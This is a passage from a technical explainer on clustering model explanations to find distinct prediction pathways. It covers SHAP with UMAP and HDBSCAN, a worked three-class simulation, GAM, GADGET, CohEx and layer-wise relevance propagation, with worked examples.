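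The map is useful mainly for seeing which samples are neighbours. In *Understanding UMAP*, Coenen and Pearce (2019) warn that the size of a cluster on the map is essentially meaningless, because the algorithm measures distance differently in crowded and sparse regions. The distance between two clusters may also mean nothing. If the user sets the number of neighbours too low, even random noise can appear as clusters. Coenen and Pearce recommend drawing several maps with different settings, since the layout is also partly random and can differ between two runs with the same settings.

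It therefore matters whether researchers cluster the original SHAP values or the positions on the map. Lin and Fukuyama cluster the SHAP values and use the map for viewing, and *Prediction of cognitive performance by demographics, sleep, and brain morphometry* (2026) does the same. *Explainable Mortality Prediction for Liver Transplant Candidates with Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) clusters the map positions instead, on the grounds that fewer dimensions make clustering more effective. Any false gap on the map can then become a boundary between groups of patients.

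### HDBSCAN: finding dense groups

HDBSCAN, an algorithm by Campello, Moulavi and Sander, finds clusters in regions where samples are densely packed. The user does not have to choose the number of clusters, and the algorithm can label some samples as *noise* instead of assigning them to a cluster.

Suppose a long, straight trail of stray samples connects two dense groups. Neighbouring samples are 1 unit apart on the trail and 0.1 units apart in the groups. A simple algorithm that links all samples up to 1 unit apart would join the two groups, because the trail acts as a bridge. *How HDBSCAN Works*, a tutorial for the hdbscan software library, describes how the algorithm reduces this problem by moving isolated samples further away. It measures the distance from each sample to its *k*th nearest neighbour, the *core distance*, which is large in sparse regions. The new distance between samples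 *a* and *b* is the largest of three numbers:

$$d_{\text{new}}(a,b)=\max\{\text{core}_k(a),\ \text{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

A sample in the middle of the trail has two neighbours 1 unit away, two more 2 units away, and its fifth nearest neighbour 3 units away. If *k* is 5, its distance to the next sample increases from 1 to 3. Inside the groups, the fifth nearest neighbour is at most 0.5 units away, so neighbouring samples there stay within 0.5 units of each other. A cutoff of 1 now breaks the trail but leaves both groups intact.

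HDBSCAN then works through all possible cutoffs, from large to small. At a large cutoff, all the samples are linked. As the cutoff shrinks, links break and the samples separate into smaller groups. The user sets a minimum cluster size. If a group that breaks off is smaller than this, HDBSCAN treats its samples as leaving the cluster. If both parts of a split are large enough, it counts them as two new clusters.

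This produces a family tree of clusters, from which HDBSCAN selects those that last longest. It converts each distance into *λ* = 1/distance, so that *λ* rises as the cutoff falls. Each sample contributes the increase in *λ* between the appearance of the cluster and the sample's departure:

$$\text{stability}=\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{cluster}}(\lambda_p-\lambda_{\text{birth}})$$

For example, if a cluster of 100 samples appears at a distance of 5 and splits in half at a distance of 4, its stability is 100 × (1/4 − 1/5) = 5. If both halves hold together until the distance falls to 1, their combined stability is 100 × (1 − 1/4) = 75, so HDBSCAN would report the two halves as clusters rather than the original cluster.

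The user's settings still indirectly affect the number of clusters. A larger *k* makes the algorithm treat more samples as isolated, and a smaller minimum cluster size lets it report smaller groups.

### Reading the clusters

HDBSCAN gives each sample a cluster number but doesn't show what the members of a cluster have in common. The SHAP values show which features mattered in each cluster, but not what values those features had. A blood pressure reading might raise the predicted risk because it is very high or because it is very low. Lin and Fukuyama therefore compare the clusters' average feature values in the raw data.

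Another option is to describe each cluster by a rule. In *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis*, Cohen, Huan and Ni (2023) clustered the SHAP values of a model that detects machine faults, then used a program called SkopeRules to search for rules that pick out each cluster. To keep the rules readable, they allowed at most two conditions per rule and only the ten features with the largest average SHAP values. They also required the rules to use the original measurements, so an engineer could check them against the machine.

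### A simulation with known pathways

Lin and Fukuyama generated 1,500 samples with ten features, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀. Each value was a random number between −5 and 5, with all values equally likely. Every sample belonged to one of three classes, and two formulas determined the scores for the first two:

$$f_1=4\,(x_1x_2+x_1+x_2)+m_1$$

$$f_2=4\,(x_1x_2-x_1-x_2)+m_2$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the contributions of the eight minor features. To calculate them, Lin and Fukuyama multiplied each minor feature by a random weight, mostly between −2 and 2, and added up the results, with separate weights for each score. The third class always had a score of 0. Lin and Fukuyama converted the scores into probabilities:

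$$p_1=\frac{e^{f_1}}{1+e^{f_1}+e^{f_2}},\qquad p_2=\frac{e^{f_2}}{1+e^{f_1}+e^{f_2}},\qquad p_3=\frac{1}{1+e^{f_1}+e^{f_2}}$$

Each sample's class was then drawn at random according to these probabilities, so the class is nearly certain when one score is far above the others and uncertain when the scores are close.

If we leave out the minor features, a sample with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 3 has *f*₁ = 60 and *f*₂ = 12, so it almost certainly belongs to class 1. With both features at −3, the scores are reversed and the sample belongs to class 2. When one feature is 3 and the other is −3, both scores are −36, far below class 3's fixed score of 0, so class 3 is almost certain. A sample can therefore be assigned to class 3 because *x*₁ is positive and *x*₂ is negative, or because the signs are the other way around.

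Class 3 is not always the most likely class when *x*₁ and *x*₂ have opposite signs, though. A sample with *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = −0.5 has *f*₁ = 4 and *f*₂ = −16, which gives class 1 a probability of 98%. Half of all samples have opposite signs, but class 3 is the most likely class in only about 37% of the area that *x*₁ and *x*₂ cover. Lin and Fukuyama's test sets of 450 samples fit this figure, with 159 samples (35%) from class 3 in 2025 and 170 (38%) in 2026.

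### The exact SHAP values

The formulas are simple enough to calculate the SHAP values of the true scores by hand. All features are independent and have an average of 0, so the average score is also 0.

Take *f*₁ and reveal *x*₁ first. While *x*₂ is unknown, the expected value of the product 4*x*₁*x*₂ is 0, so the expected score changes by 4*x*₁. If *x*₂ is already known, revealing *x*₁ changes the score by 4*x*₁ + 4*x*₁*x*₂. The SHAP value is the average of the two steps. The same reasoning applies to *x*₂:

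$$\phi_1(f_1)=4x_1+2x_1x_2,\qquad \phi_2(f_1)=4x_2+2x_1x_2$$

Each feature keeps its own term and receives half of the product, in line with the rule in Lundberg and colleagues that two features share their interaction equally. For *f*₂ only the signs of the separate terms change:

$$\phi_1(f_2)=-4x_1+2x_1x_2,\qquad \phi_2(f_2)=-4x_2+2x_1x_2$$

A minor feature *x*ᵢ has no interactions, so its SHAP value is its weight times *x*ᵢ. The table shows the SHAP values of *x*₁ and *x*₂ for four samples in which the minor features are 0.

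| (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Most likely class | Attributions for *f*₁ | Total | Attributions for *f*₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1 | (30, 30) | 60 | (6, 6) | 12 |
| (−3, −3) | 2 | (6, 6) | 12 | (30, 30) | 60 |
| (3, −3) | 3 | (−6, −30) | −36 | (−30, −6) | −36 |
| (−3, 3) | 3 | (−30, −6) | −36 | (−6, −30) | −36 |

The two class 3 samples have the same totals but different attributions. For (3, −3), the negative *x*₂ is the main evidence against class 1, and the positive *x*₁ is the main evidence against class 2. For (−3, 3), the features swap roles. As in the A-or-B example, averaging the two samples would hide the difference, because every averaged attribution would be −18.

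Flattening gives the rows (−6, −30, −30, −6) and (−30, −6, −6, −30), with the two attributions to *x*₁ first. These rows are 48 units apart, while differences in the eight minor features typically separate the SHAP values of two random samples by about 16. In the raw data, the two samples are 8.5 apart, while the minor features typically separate two random samples by 11.5. The difference between the pathways is therefore three times as large as the background variation in the SHAP values, but smaller than the background variation in the raw data.

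The formulas also show why an analyst needs the attributions for all the classes. Reversing the signs of both *x*₁ and *x*₂ swaps *f*₁ and *f*₂ and leaves the probability of class 3 unchanged, so (3, −3) and (−3, 3) have identical SHAP values for that probability. An analyst who explained only the probability of the predicted class, as people often do, would see no difference between the pathways, because they differ only in the evidence against the other two classes.

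### What the clustering found

On a UMAP map of the raw data, Lin and Fukuyama saw no meaningful clusters, as one would expect from evenly spread features.

HDBSCAN found four clusters in the SHAP values. The averages of *x*₁ and *x*₂ were both positive in one cluster and both negative in another. The other two clusters belonged to class 3, one with a positive *x*₁ and a negative *x*₂ and the other with the signs reversed. HDBSCAN therefore recovered both pathways without any information about the formulas.

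The 2025 experiment used only XGBoost, which classified 90% of the test samples correctly. For the 2026 version, Lin and Fukuyama trained a single decision tree, an XGBoost model and a neural network on 70% of the samples and tested them on the rest.

| Model (2026) | Accuracy | Share of class 3 samples identified |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 89% | 86% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 93% |
| Neural network | 96% | 94% |

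All three models were worse at identifying class 3 than the other two classes, probably because it borders both. Each model's SHAP values formed the same four main clusters, but the tree's values also formed many small clusters that matched its individual leaves.

This agreement is good evidence that the result does not depend on one type of model, though it is weaker evidence than three independent discoveries would be. Lin and Fukuyama ran HDBSCAN on the SHAP values of one model and used the groups to colour the maps of all three. They identify this model as the neural network in the text but as XGBoost in a caption. They judged by eye that the colours matched the clusters on each map, and did not calculate how well separate clusterings would have agreed.

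### Where the gaps come from

The exact SHAP values explain why the two pathways have different attributions, but not why there are gaps between the clusters. The exact values change gradually with *x*₁ and *x*₂, so plotting them for all possible samples would give a continuous surface shaped like a saddle. The samples would be about five times as dense in the middle, where the four sign combinations meet, as at the corners. HDBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparser ones, so we wouldn't expect it to divide this surface into four.

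The gaps therefore probably come from the trained models. A model learns from the class labels, not the true scores. Over most of the area the class is nearly certain, so learning whether a score is 30 or 60 barely improves the model's fit to the labels. Tree-based models also have constant outputs between the thresholds where they split the data. Two samples with the same signs can then have almost the same attributions even if their feature values are very different, while a small step across a threshold can change the attributions sharply. Explaining probabilities instead of scores has a similar effect, since a probability levels off as it approaches 0 or 1.

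The two pathways are still real. The models use different evidence for the two kinds of class 3 sample, as do the formulas that generated the data. But the raw samples are evenly spread, so the four clusters are not four separate populations. The boundaries between them mark where the models' behaviour changes.

### Waterfall plots

A *waterfall plot* shows how a prediction builds up from its attributions. It starts at the average output and adds one bar for each feature, with each bar beginning where the previous one ended. The last bar ends at the model's output for the sample.

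Lin and Fukuyama give an example from the census data, where the output is the *log-odds* of earning more than $50,000. A log-odds of 0 means a probability of 50%, and negative values mean a lower probability. For one person, the output was −6.75, or a probability of about 0.1%. Capital gains had by far the longest bar, because the person had made no profit from selling shares or property.

A bar can show a feature's attribution when the model has one output. With several classes, each feature has an attribution for each class, so Lin and Fukuyama replace the bar with an arrow that has one coordinate per attribution. They join the arrows end to end, starting with the longest, to form a path whose end point represents the whole prediction.

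In a plot of the simulation's samples, with the score for class 1 on the horizontal axis and the score for class 2 on the vertical axis, every path starts at the average, (0, 0). For the sample (3, −3), the arrow for *x*₁ is (−6, −30) and the arrow for *x*₂ is (−30, −6), so the path goes steeply down to (−6, −30) and then mostly left to (−36, −36). For (−3, 3), the arrow for *x*₁ goes mostly left to (−30, −6), and the arrow for *x*₂ then goes steeply down to the same end point.

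Different pathways can produce paths of the same shape. The samples (4, −2) and (−2, 4), whose features also have opposite signs, are an example. For (4, −2), the longer arrow is (0, −32) and belongs to *x*₁, and the shorter is (−24, −8) and belongs to *x*₂. For (−2, 4), the same two arrows belong to the opposite features. Since the longest arrow comes first, both paths follow exactly the same line and can only be told apart by their feature labels.

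Plotting three or more classes takes more than two dimensions. One solution is to plot only two classes, which helps compare them but hides the rest. The other is *principal component analysis*, which finds the flat surface that preserves as much of the paths' variation as possible. Its axes are mixtures of classes, so they are harder to interpret. But unlike UMAP, it keeps the arrows straight and their sums intact, so the position of an end point has a consistent meaning. Lin and Fukuyama therefore consider the paths a more reliable guide than the UMAP map to how clusters relate to one another.

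A plot of all 1,500 paths would be too tangled to read, so they average the SHAP values in each cluster and draw one path per cluster. In the simulation, the arrows for *x*₁ and *x*₂ dominated the paths for all three models. The two class 3 clusters followed different paths to nearby end points. The same kind of plot helped them interpret the clusters in their Alzheimer's study.

Averaging the paths in a cluster can hide differences between them, just as averaging over a whole class can hide the clusters. *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes* (2026), a study of migraine patients, instead plots one representative patient from each cluster. Each plot explains an actual prediction, but the reader has to trust that the patient is typical.

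### A fifth cluster

When Lin and Fukuyama repeated the 2025 analysis with a finer clustering, the cluster with positive *x*₁ and *x*₂ split in two. The two new clusters had almost the same paths, except that the arrows for one minor feature, *x*₉, pointed in opposite directions. In the raw data, *x*₉ had large negative values in one cluster and was slightly positive on average in the other.

Lin and Fukuyama regard this as a sign that the method is stable, because it picked up a small difference without changing the four main clusters. But in the formulas for both scores, *x*₉ contributes a weight times its value, so its contribution changes steadily across its range, with no threshold at which a new kind of reason begins. The fifth cluster may instead reflect a threshold in the XGBoost model or simply the finer HDBSCAN setting.

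We can reject the fifth cluster as a separate pathway because we know the simulation's formulas. In real patients, a cluster that depends on a minor feature could be a rare form of a disease or an arbitrary cut through a continuous range, and we would have no formulas to check.

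## When should two explanations count as the same?

Researchers have to choose how to measure the distance between two explanations before they can cluster them. The same sample can fall into different groups depending on the measure.

Suppose a dementia model flags three patients, and its attributions to the memory score and the brain scan are (0.6, 0.2), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4). The *Euclidean* (straight-line) distance is 0.32 between the first two patients and 0.22 between the first and third, so the first patient's explanation is closer to the third's. But the first two patients have the same 3-to-1 ratio of memory to scan evidence and differ only in the strength of that evidence. *Cosine distance*, which Bensmail uses, compares only the directions of the vectors. It is 0 between the first two patients and 0.06 between the first and third, so by this measure the first patient's explanation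 is closer to the second's.

For SHAP values, the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance matters when samples in the same class have different scores. If the scores are equal, two SHAP vectors that point the same way are normally identical, because their values add up to the same total. Euclidean distance can separate confident predictions from borderline ones that rest on the same evidence. Cosine distance keeps them together, but it is unreliable when all of a sample's attributions are close to zero, because small errors then determine the vector's direction.

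*Jaccard distance* compares only which features each explanation relies on, not how much each feature matters. If one explanation relies on A, B and C and another on B, C and D, they share two of four features, and the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists many more measures, and there is no standard one.

### Global Attribution Mapping

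Another way to compare explanations is by how they rank features. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) proposed Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), which groups samples by the order and weight of their most important features.

GAM first removes the signs of a sample's attributions and divides them by their sum, so that each feature *i* has a share of the total:

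$$p_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|}$$

In the A-or-B example, the SHAP values (0.375, −0.125) and (−0.125, 0.375) become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75).

It then ranks the features by share. For two explanations, let *p<sub>i</sub>* and *q<sub>i</sub>* be the shares of feature *i*, and *r<sub>i</sub>* and *s<sub>i</sub>* its ranks. The *weighted Kendall distance* adds a penalty for every pair of features that the two explanations rank in opposite orders:

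$$d_K=\sum_{i<j}p_iq_i\,p_jq_j\;\mathbf 1\bigl[(r_i-r_j)(s_i-s_j)<0\bigr]$$

The symbol **1**[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The *weighted Spearman distance* depends on how many places each feature moves:

$$d_S=\sum_i p_iq_i\,(r_i-s_i)^2$$

Suppose one explanation gives two features shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and another gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The product of each feature's two shares is 0.1875. The features change order, so the Kendall distance is 0.1875 × 0.1875, or about 0.035. Each feature moves one place, so the Spearman distance is 0.1875 + 0.1875 = 0.375. The Euclidean distance is about 0.707. These distances are on different scales, so it is more useful to compare how the measures rank several pairs of explanations.

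| Pair of explanations | Kendall | Spearman | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0 | 0 | 0.679 |
| (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) | 0.062 | 0.500 | 0.028 |
| (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) | 0.035 | 0.375 | 0.707 |
| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) | 0.002 | 0.095 | 1.273 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.414 |

The rank distances are largest for two explanations that are almost the same and fall to zero for two that have nothing in common, because the formulas multiply each feature's shares in the two explanations. If a feature is decisive in one explanation and negligible in the other, the product is close to zero and the feature adds little to the distance, even though this is the kind of difference that separates two pathways. With many features, a large change of rank can partly offset this in the Spearman distance. Ibrahim and colleagues describe both measures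 as proper distance metrics, but a proper metric is zero only between identical items, and these formulas do not meet that condition.

GAM forms the groups using *k-medoids*. The user chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the algorithm picks *k* explanations at random as centres, or *medoids*. It assigns every sample to the nearest medoid, then replaces each medoid with the group member that has the smallest total distance to the others, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. GAM reports each medoid and the size of its group. Each medoid is the explanation of an actual sample, whereas an average of explanations might not match any sample.

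### Testing the groups

Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data with two features, A and B, and two classes. In half of the samples, both features were between 0 and 2, and only A determined the class. In the other half, both were between 3 and 5, and only B determined the class. They trained a small neural network that classified 99% of test samples correctly, then used LIME to explain its predictions for 2,000 test samples.

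| Samples where A determines the class | Group 1: size and shares (A, B) | Group 2: size and shares (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 953 (0.93, 0.07) | 1,047 (0.05, 0.95) |
| 75% | 1,436 (0.94, 0.06) | 564 (0.13, 0.87) |

The group sizes are close to the true proportions, but matching sizes do not prove that the right samples are in each group. The test was also easy, because the two kinds of sample occupy separate areas of the raw data and ordinary clustering could have found them without explanations. With only two features, there are also only two possible rankings. All explanations that rank A first are at distance zero from one another, so GAM was just sorting the samples by their top feature.

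The groups depended heavily on the attribution method. When Ibrahim and colleagues used Integrated Gradients instead of LIME on the balanced data, the groups had 610 and 1,390 samples, but these sizes changed greatly with the method's chosen starting point. With DeepLIFT, which also needs a starting point, both the group sizes and the feature shares varied greatly.

They also trained a network to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones and explained 1,000 samples with each of the three methods. Each method produced three groups, but the groups differed. With DeepLIFT, the most important feature was the colour of the spore print for 54% of the mushrooms and odour for the rest. With Integrated Gradients, the main contrast was in "population", a feature that describes how densely the mushrooms grow. It was among the five most important features for 74% of the samples but mattered less for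 the others.

Ibrahim and colleagues emphasise the agreement between the three methods, which all ranked odour and spore-print colour high. But methods can agree on the important features and still group the mushrooms differently. Checking this would require counting how often two mushrooms that share a group under one method also share a group under another, which the published comparison does not do.

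### How many groups?

In k-medoids, the user has to choose *k*. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest starting with the *silhouette score*, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987. For each sample, *a* is the average distance to the other members of its group, and *b* is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If a sample is on average 1 unit from its own group and 4 units from the nearest other group, its score is 0.75. A score near 0 means the sample lies between two groups, and a negative score means it is closer to the other group. The user computes the average score for each of several values of *k* and picks the value with the highest average.

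On the Iris data, which contain measurements of three flower species, the averages were 0.65 for two groups, 0.95 for three and 0.78 for four. The three groups matched the three predicted species, with one exception. GAM had therefore found different reasons for different predictions rather than for the same prediction. Researchers looking for pathways need to cluster each predicted class separately.

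In the artificial data, the silhouette score was highest for two groups, which was almost inevitable with GAM's distances. When *k* is 2, samples with the same ranking are at distance zero from one another, so *a* is 0 and every score is 1, the maximum. The score is also undefined for a single group, so it cannot show that a class has only one pathway. Using it to choose *k* always gives at least two groups, even if every sample has much the same explanation.

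The score also depends on the distance measure. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which clusters attributions to the internal connections of language models, uses Jaccard distance because it gave higher silhouette scores than cosine or Euclidean distance. A high score means that the groups are compact and well separated under the chosen measure, but not that the measure captures the differences that matter.

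### What the signs add

GAM's first step discards the difference between evidence for a prediction and evidence against it. In the A-or-B example, the SHAP values are (0.125, 0.125) when both features are present and (−0.375, −0.375) when both are absent. After the signs are removed and the values are scaled to sum to 1, both explanations become (0.5, 0.5), even though the model outputs 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

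Clustering each class separately prevents that mix-up but can still leave others. The dementia model may flag two patients, one with attributions (0.6, 0.2) and the other with (0.6, −0.2). The scan supports the diagnosis for the first patient and counts against it for the second, but both explanations become (0.75, 0.25) when their absolute values are scaled to sum to 1.

Two explanations can give every feature the same importance even when the model follows different rules. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) discusses a model that outputs *x*₂ when *x*₁ is positive or zero and −*x*₂ when *x*₁ is negative. The paper measures a feature's importance by the squared change in the output when the feature is unknown. This is *x*₂² for both features under either rule, so the importances cannot distinguish the two rules. To fix this, the paper also includes the signed change.

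The remedy works only if *x*₂ always has the same sign. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give an output of 1 and have the same signed and squared changes. If both features are independent and symmetric around zero, the SHAP values are also identical, at 0.5 for each feature. But raising *x*₂ would increase the output for the first input and lower it for the second.

### Splitting feature effects by region

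Researchers can see such differences by varying one feature of a sample, holding the others fixed, and plotting the output as an *individual conditional expectation* curve. Averaging these curves over all samples gives a *partial dependence* curve, which can hide effects that run in opposite directions for different samples.

In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) give an example in which the outcome rises by 3 for each unit of *x*₁ if *x*₃ is positive and falls by 3 otherwise. They trained a neural network on 500 samples from this example. The average curve for *x*₁ was nearly flat, as if the feature had no effect. After they divided the samples at *x*₃ = −0.003, almost exactly where the rule changes, the curve rose in one region and fell in the other.

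One way to find such regions is to cluster the curves first and look for rules afterwards. *VINE* (2019) does this by grouping curves by shape and giving each cluster a readable label. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) tested VINE on data where one feature's slope is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two other features. With two clusters, VINE separated the curves sensibly by the more influential of those two features. When it started with five, it merged clusters with similar rules until three remained, two of which still contained curves with clearly different effects.

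REPID therefore searches for the rules directly, one feature at a time. GADGET, the method in the 2023 paper, extends this to several features at once. The user chooses the features whose effects need explaining and the features that may define the regions. GADGET then tries every threshold on every defining feature and measures how much the curves vary within the two resulting regions. For a region *A*, this variation is

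$$R(A)=\sum_j\sum_{x}\sum_{i\in A}\bigl[h_{ij}(x)-\bar h_{Aj}(x)\bigr]^2$$

Here *h<sub>ij</sub>(x)* is the height of sample *i*'s curve for feature *j* at the value *x*, after subtracting the curve's average. The second term is the average height of all these curves in the region. GADGET chooses the threshold with the lowest total for the two regions, then repeats the search inside each. It stops when the regions become too small, it reaches a maximum number of levels, or a split improves the fit much less than the previous one did.

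GADGET produces a decision tree with an average curve for each feature in each region. It also reports *R*², the share of the original variation that the splits removed. In the example above, a single split removed 98.6% of the variation for *x*₁.

Herbinger and colleagues applied GADGET to a model of COMPAS, a commercial system that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. They trained this model to predict the system's high and low ratings for 3,373 defendants. GADGET split the defendants by age, at about 32, and then by number of previous crimes, which removed 86% of the variation. On average, the model predicted only slightly higher risk for African-American than for white defendants. The gap was larger in two of the four groups: older defendants with more previous crimes and younger defendants with fewer.

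In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, one split between working days and other days removed 88% of the variation in the effects of the hour and the type of day. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

GADGET does not group samples by their predictions, so each COMPAS region can contain both high and low ratings and is not yet a pathway. To find pathways, an analyst would have to select the defendants with high ratings and check whether the reasons for those ratings differ between regions.

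The regions also depend on how GADGET measures effects. Herbinger and colleagues repeated the *x*₁ and *x*₃ example 30 times with the two features strongly correlated (0.9). When GADGET used partial dependence curves from a neural network, it split on the wrong feature first in 30% of the runs, because the curves included unrealistic combinations of values. It chose the right feature every time when it used *accumulated local effects*, which rely only on small changes around values that occur together in the data.

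### Cohort explanations

A *cohort explanation* describes a model's behaviour for one group of samples. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, illustrate the idea with a model that predicts a disease from a patient's age and the share of relatives who have had it. They count a feature as important if a small change in it would reverse the prediction. Averaged over all patients, age matters more than family history, but three groups show different patterns:

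- For young patients with a strong family history, both features matter.
- For middle-aged patients, and young ones with little family history, only age matters.
- For older patients, neither matters, since no small change would reverse the prediction.

CohEx, their method for finding such groups, gives each group a centre in the input data and assigns every sample to the nearest centre. It looks for centres that minimise

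$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in X_j}\lVert w_j(x)-e_j\rVert^2+\lambda\sqrt{\max\!\left(\frac{k-k^*}{n},0\right)}$$

The first term is the average squared distance between a sample's explanation, *w<sub>j</sub>(x)*, and the average explanation of its group, *e<sub>j</sub>*. The second is a penalty for dividing the *n* samples into more than the desired number of groups, *k\**. The user sets the penalty's strength, *λ*.

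CohEx recalculates the explanations as the groups change, using only each group's own samples as the comparison group. An example from Amoukou and Brunel shows why this can help. Their model outputs *x*₁ + *x*₂ when *x*₆ is negative and *x*₃ + *x*₄ when *x*₆ is positive. If all features are independent and evenly distributed between −1 and 1, a sample with a negative *x*₆ has a SHAP value of 0.75*x*₁ for the first feature and 0.25*x*₃ for the third, even though the third has no influence on its output. The 0.25*x*₃ comes from feature orders in which *x*₃ is revealed before *x*₆. If the comparison group contains only samples with a negative *x*₆, the values become *x*₁ and 0.

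Recalculation also helped GADGET when Herbinger and colleagues used SHAP values instead of curves. In data with several layers of interactions, GADGET went beyond the first split in 87% of runs on an XGBoost model when it recalculated the values in each region, but in only 10% when it didn't.

CohEx starts with random centres, assigns each sample to the nearest one, recalculates the samples' explanations, and then adds or removes centres to improve the fit. It repeats this until the fit stops improving, then starts again from new random centres and keeps the best result. It outputs non-overlapping groups, each with an average explanation. Because a nearest centre is harder to use as a rule than a threshold on age, Meng and colleagues describe each group by its most distinctive feature values.

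### When is a readable rule worth a looser fit?

Meng and colleagues compared four ways of dividing the bicycle data into four groups. They adapted REPID to split SHAP values instead of curves. The *single-pass* method uses centres as CohEx does, but never recalculates the explanations. Spread is the average squared distance between a sample's explanation and its group's average explanation. Stability measures how well the groups from repeated runs agree, where 100% means identical groups and 0% means no more agreement than expected by chance.

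| Method | What defines a group | Spread | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPID (adapted) | Thresholds on features | 1.16 | 100% |
| VINE | Similar explanations only | 0.66 | 80% |
| Single-pass | Nearest centre | 0.48 | 39% |
| CohEx | Nearest centre, with recalculation | 0.32 | 44% |

The threshold rules fit the explanations least closely, but only they gave the same groups every time. Comparing REPID with the single-pass method is the fairest test of the rules themselves, because neither recalculates the explanations. Some of the gap may still come from the search algorithms. VINE could form any groups, so with a perfect search it would have fitted at least as well as the single-pass method, but it fitted worse.

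The loss from using a readable rule varies with the task. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the spread was negligibly higher with REPID (1.35) than with CohEx (1.31), while stability was 100% with REPID and 33% with CohEx. Amoukou and Brunel instead measured the loss by checking what share of the features that truly mattered for each sample were ranked highest by their method. In their simplest artificial model, the method found 97% of these features when a clustering algorithm formed the groups and 90% when a decision tree did. In a model with more complex interactions, it found 67% and 50%.

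Rules work best when a feature's effect changes abruptly. In Lin and Fukuyama's simulation, the effect of *x*₁ on the score for class 1 changes smoothly with *x*₂. One split at *x*₂ = 0 would remove 75% of the variation in that effect, and four equal regions would remove 94%, but no finite number of regions would remove all of it. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) make the same point about smooth effects in *GRANITE*, which brings REPID, GADGET, VINE and CohEx into one mathematical framework.

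GRANITE searches for regions in which different explanation methods agree. It builds on *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024), which divides the input into regions where the model is nearly additive, meaning that each feature's effect hardly depends on the others. For a boosted-tree model on the bicycle data, one level of splits left 30% of the disagreement between individual and average curves, two levels left 12%, and three left 4%. But three levels can produce up to eight regions for a reader to interpret.

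A looser fit is worth accepting when people have to apply the groups to new cases or check them against outside knowledge. A court could look up which COMPAS region a defendant belongs to, and a critic could test whether the model treats that region fairly. A close fit matters more in a first search for unknown pathways, because a coarse rule could merge two pathways before anyone notices them. Analysts can also do both by clustering the explanations and then training a decision tree to predict each sample's cluster from its features. When Amoukou and Brunel did this for their two-part model, the tree split first on the sign of *x*₆, the feature that determines which formula applies.

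## How are different reasons found in image classifiers?

The features in a photograph are pixels, which don't have a fixed meaning the way age does in a patient record. A pixel in the same position can show a horse's ear in one picture and grass in the next. Two pictures can therefore have very different attribution vectors even if a model recognised the same object in both.

Pictures also have too many features for an exact Shapley calculation, which requires the expected output for every possible subset of features. A picture of 227 × 227 pixels has 51,529 features. Researchers who look for pathways in image classifiers have often used a faster attribution method, *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which needs only one backward pass through the network.

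### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. LRP starts from the score for a class and works back towards the pixels. At each neuron, it divides the neuron's share of the score, called its *relevance*, among the neurons that fed into it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the rule as

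$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the next layer, usually the output of *i* times the weight of the connection. The fraction is the share of *j*'s input that came from *i*, and *R<sub>j</sub>* is the relevance that *j* has already received. No relevance is lost between layers, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the whole score, whereas SHAP values add up to the difference between the score and the average score.

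Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1, two neurons in the middle and one output:

$$h_1=x_1+2x_2=4,\qquad h_2=3x_1-2x_2=4,\qquad f=h_1+0.5\,h_2=6$$

The output of 6 consists of 4 from *h*₁ and 2 from *h*₂, so these are their relevances. *x*₁ and *x*₂ each contribute half of the input to *h*₁, so each receives 2. The input to *h*₂ is 6 from *x*₁ and −2 from *x*₂, so *x*₁ receives 6/4 of *h*₂'s relevance and *x*₂ receives −2/4.

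| Input | Through *h*₁ | Through *h*₂ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| *x*₂ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 6 |

A Shapley calculation that compares this input with (0, 0) gives 4.5 and 1.5 instead, because it also includes the case where *x*₁ is 0. In that case *h*₂ would output zero, so *x*₂ could not lower the score through it. LRP uses only the values the network produced for the actual input.

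One version of the rule ignores negative contributions, so *h*₂ would pass all its relevance to *x*₁ and the resulting relevances would be 4 and 2. Relevances therefore depend on the version used, much as SHAP values depend on the comparison group. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions for different models and layers.

Drawn as a picture, the relevances of all the pixels form a heatmap.

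### Spectral Relevance Analysis

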